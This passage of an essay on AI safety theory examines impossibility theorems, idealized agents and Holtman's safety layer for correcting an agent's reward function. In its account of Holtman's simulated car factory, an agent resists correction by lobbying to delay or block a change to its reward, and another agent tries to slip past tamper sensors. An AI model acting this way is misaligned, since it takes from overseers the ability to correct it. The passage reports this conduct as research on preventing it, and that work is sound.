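Impossibility theorems also depend on premises. One such theorem is that no agent can reliably learn to behave well if its reward signal may be corrupted. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that this holds only without simplifying assumptions, and that enough cross-checking between sources of reward can avoid the problem. Designers can use such a theorem to identify what they must add.

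Yampolskiy's theorem that people cannot control AI relies on an order that refers to itself, much like "disobey this order". No agent can carry out such an order, so perfect control in this strict sense is impossible. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same proof applies to control over humans, and even to self-control. It therefore can't show that AI is harder to control than a person.

They conclude that these theorems rule out absolute guarantees of safety but not probabilistic ones. A safety case only needs to show that the probability of harm is low enough, so most of these results don't undermine it.

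### A claim about every useful network

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, makes the much broader claim that every useful universal approximator is full of points where a small change to the input causes a catastrophic failure, and that perfect alignment is therefore mathematically impossible. Universal approximators are networks that can approximate any continuous function if they are large enough, and most modern networks qualify.

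Yao counts the boundary where a ReLU neuron switches on or off as a place of catastrophe, although the output does not jump there and only its slope changes. The two-neuron controller from the earlier discussion of neural network verifiers has two such boundaries, yet a short proof shows that its output never exceeds 2. By one of Yao's calculations, the largest safe network has a complexity of about 0.00003, measured in neurons or parameters, which would make the controller some 70,000 times too large.

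That limit comes from a faulty formula. In the formula, the dangerous share of inputs grows as the changes to the input get smaller, but it should shrink, because fewer inputs lie within a smaller distance of a boundary. Suppose 100 neurons have boundaries that are straight lines across a disc of radius 1. The points within 0.001 of one line form a strip at most 2 long and 0.002 wide. Together, the 100 strips cover an area of at most 0.4, which is 13% of the disc's area of 3.14, but Yao's formula gives practically 100%.

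The extension to smooth networks relies on a theorem by Hassler Whitney, which Yao takes to mean that almost every smooth function is dense with singular points. Whitney proved nearly the opposite for maps of the plane, where a typical map has singular points only along certain curves. Even if most functions were catastrophic, a network's ability to approximate them would not show that training produces one.

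Yao's remaining evidence, that attackers can find tiny changes that fool most image classifiers, is real. Yao treats this as proof that the tasks themselves require instability, but verifiers have proved that some useful networks keep the right label for particular images under every small change of a given kind. Yao also concedes that the failures are often latent and that a random input is unlikely to trigger one. This leaves a warning about attackers and unusual inputs, which experiments support without the theorem.

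### What idealized theory is for

MIRI has been one of the main supporters of research on idealized agents, but Muehlhauser concludes in his article that proofs can only raise people's confidence, not make them certain. He takes his examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a chosen message. The proof was correct, but its definition of an attack was too narrow. Muehlhauser expects "friendliness", MIRI's word for AI that is good for humanity, to be even harder to specify.

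The article also makes a much stronger claim about friendly AI: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The examples don't support this, because they show only that proofs can fail to deliver security.

Defenders of idealized theory often compare it to computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly by searching every line of play. He estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many for any machine to search, but the ideal made clear what practical programs should approximate. They did so by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions they reached. The comparison supports using theory to clarify a problem, but not transferring guarantees to a trained network, because programmers built those chess programs from Shannon's ideal, whereas nobody derived today's large models from AIXI.

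Leike similarly calls AIXI a "descriptive rather than prescriptive" model. It describes learning and acting without the details of computation, and is not a plan for building anything. Even in 2016, neural networks easily outperformed programs that approximated AIXI.

Richard Ngo questioned whether such a description could be accurate at all. *Something like realism about rationality* recounts that in 2018 he gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum has a simple definition that applies to every moving object. Biological fitness is a useful idea, but a biologist can't work out how a particular animal lives from a simple formula for it. If intelligence is more like fitness, theorems about perfect agents may reveal little about the AI systems people worry about.

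One reader replied with a story about astronomers who expect planets to move in circles and critics who conclude that no simple rule exists. The astronomers are wrong about the circles, but their approach, not the critics', leads to ellipses. Another reader thought that even strong doubts about realism would hardly change the value of MIRI's research. Ngo himself now accepts something very close to the view he had criticized.

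Whether a guarantee transfers to an engineered system may depend on the theorem. Momentum is useful partly because a 1% error in an object's mass causes only a 1% error in its momentum. In some results about agents, small errors also have limited effects. For example, an agent with a slightly wrong utility function has a limited loss, however long it runs. But an agent that can rewrite itself may eventually lose everything, even if it is nearly perfect.

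### Taking a proved safety layer into a factory

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) follows one theorem from an ideal agent to a building plan. People can give the agent a new reward function through an input terminal. An ordinary reward maximizer would have a reason to prevent this. If it expects a future reward of 100 under the old function and 40 under the new one, the change reduces its expected reward by 60. The safety layer adds exactly 60 to the agent's reward when the change happens, so the agent gains nothing by interfering.

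In a simulated car factory, the agent first gets twice as much reward for a petrol car as for an electric one, and people later decide to penalize petrol cars. Without the safety layer, the agent spent resources lobbying to delay the decision, and it prevented the change entirely if its lobbying was effective enough. With the layer, it did not lobby at any of the eight levels of influence Holtman tried. Holtman also proved that the agent always acts as if its current reward function will never change, provided the terminal works properly.

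Holtman stresses that any such proof holds only inside a model, and describes two ways to narrow the gap between the model and reality. One is to make the model more realistic, for example by replacing the perfect planner with a learning agent that has limited memory and computing power. The other is to bring reality closer to the model, as bridge engineers do when they assume steel has, say, only a third of its real strength, so that the bridge keeps its designed shape even in conditions they did not foresee.

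In the proof, nothing can damage the computer that runs the agent. Holtman therefore puts this computer in a separate building with five metres of empty space around it, and the agent loses reward if sensors detect anything entering that space. The penalty must be large enough to cancel whatever the agent could gain by tampering, so Holtman also caps the reward for making cars. But the penalty can't be enormous, or the agent would neglect the factory and devote all its resources to guarding the computer.

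These measures work only if the agent predicts their effects correctly. Holtman imagines an agent that paints pink polka dots on a robot and wrongly concludes that the sensors will almost certainly miss it. Engineers could estimate the risk of such a mistake in simulations, because it concerns a solid object entering a room. It is harder to estimate the risk that the agent speeds up production in a way that makes the factory explode 20 minutes later. The risk is even harder to estimate if the agent deals with people instead of machines, because people also learn and react.

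The design also requires an agent whose program calculates the expected reward under both the old and the new reward function. A language model does not perform this calculation, so Holtman's theorem does not apply to it, even if its developers keep the building secure.

Holtman expects that some of these risks will never be fully measurable, and that people will decide about them using their industry's *safety culture*, its written and unwritten rules for handling risk. These rules depend on values as well as evidence. Car engineers accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft engineers do, so one industry might approve a safety layer that another would reject on the same proof and tests.
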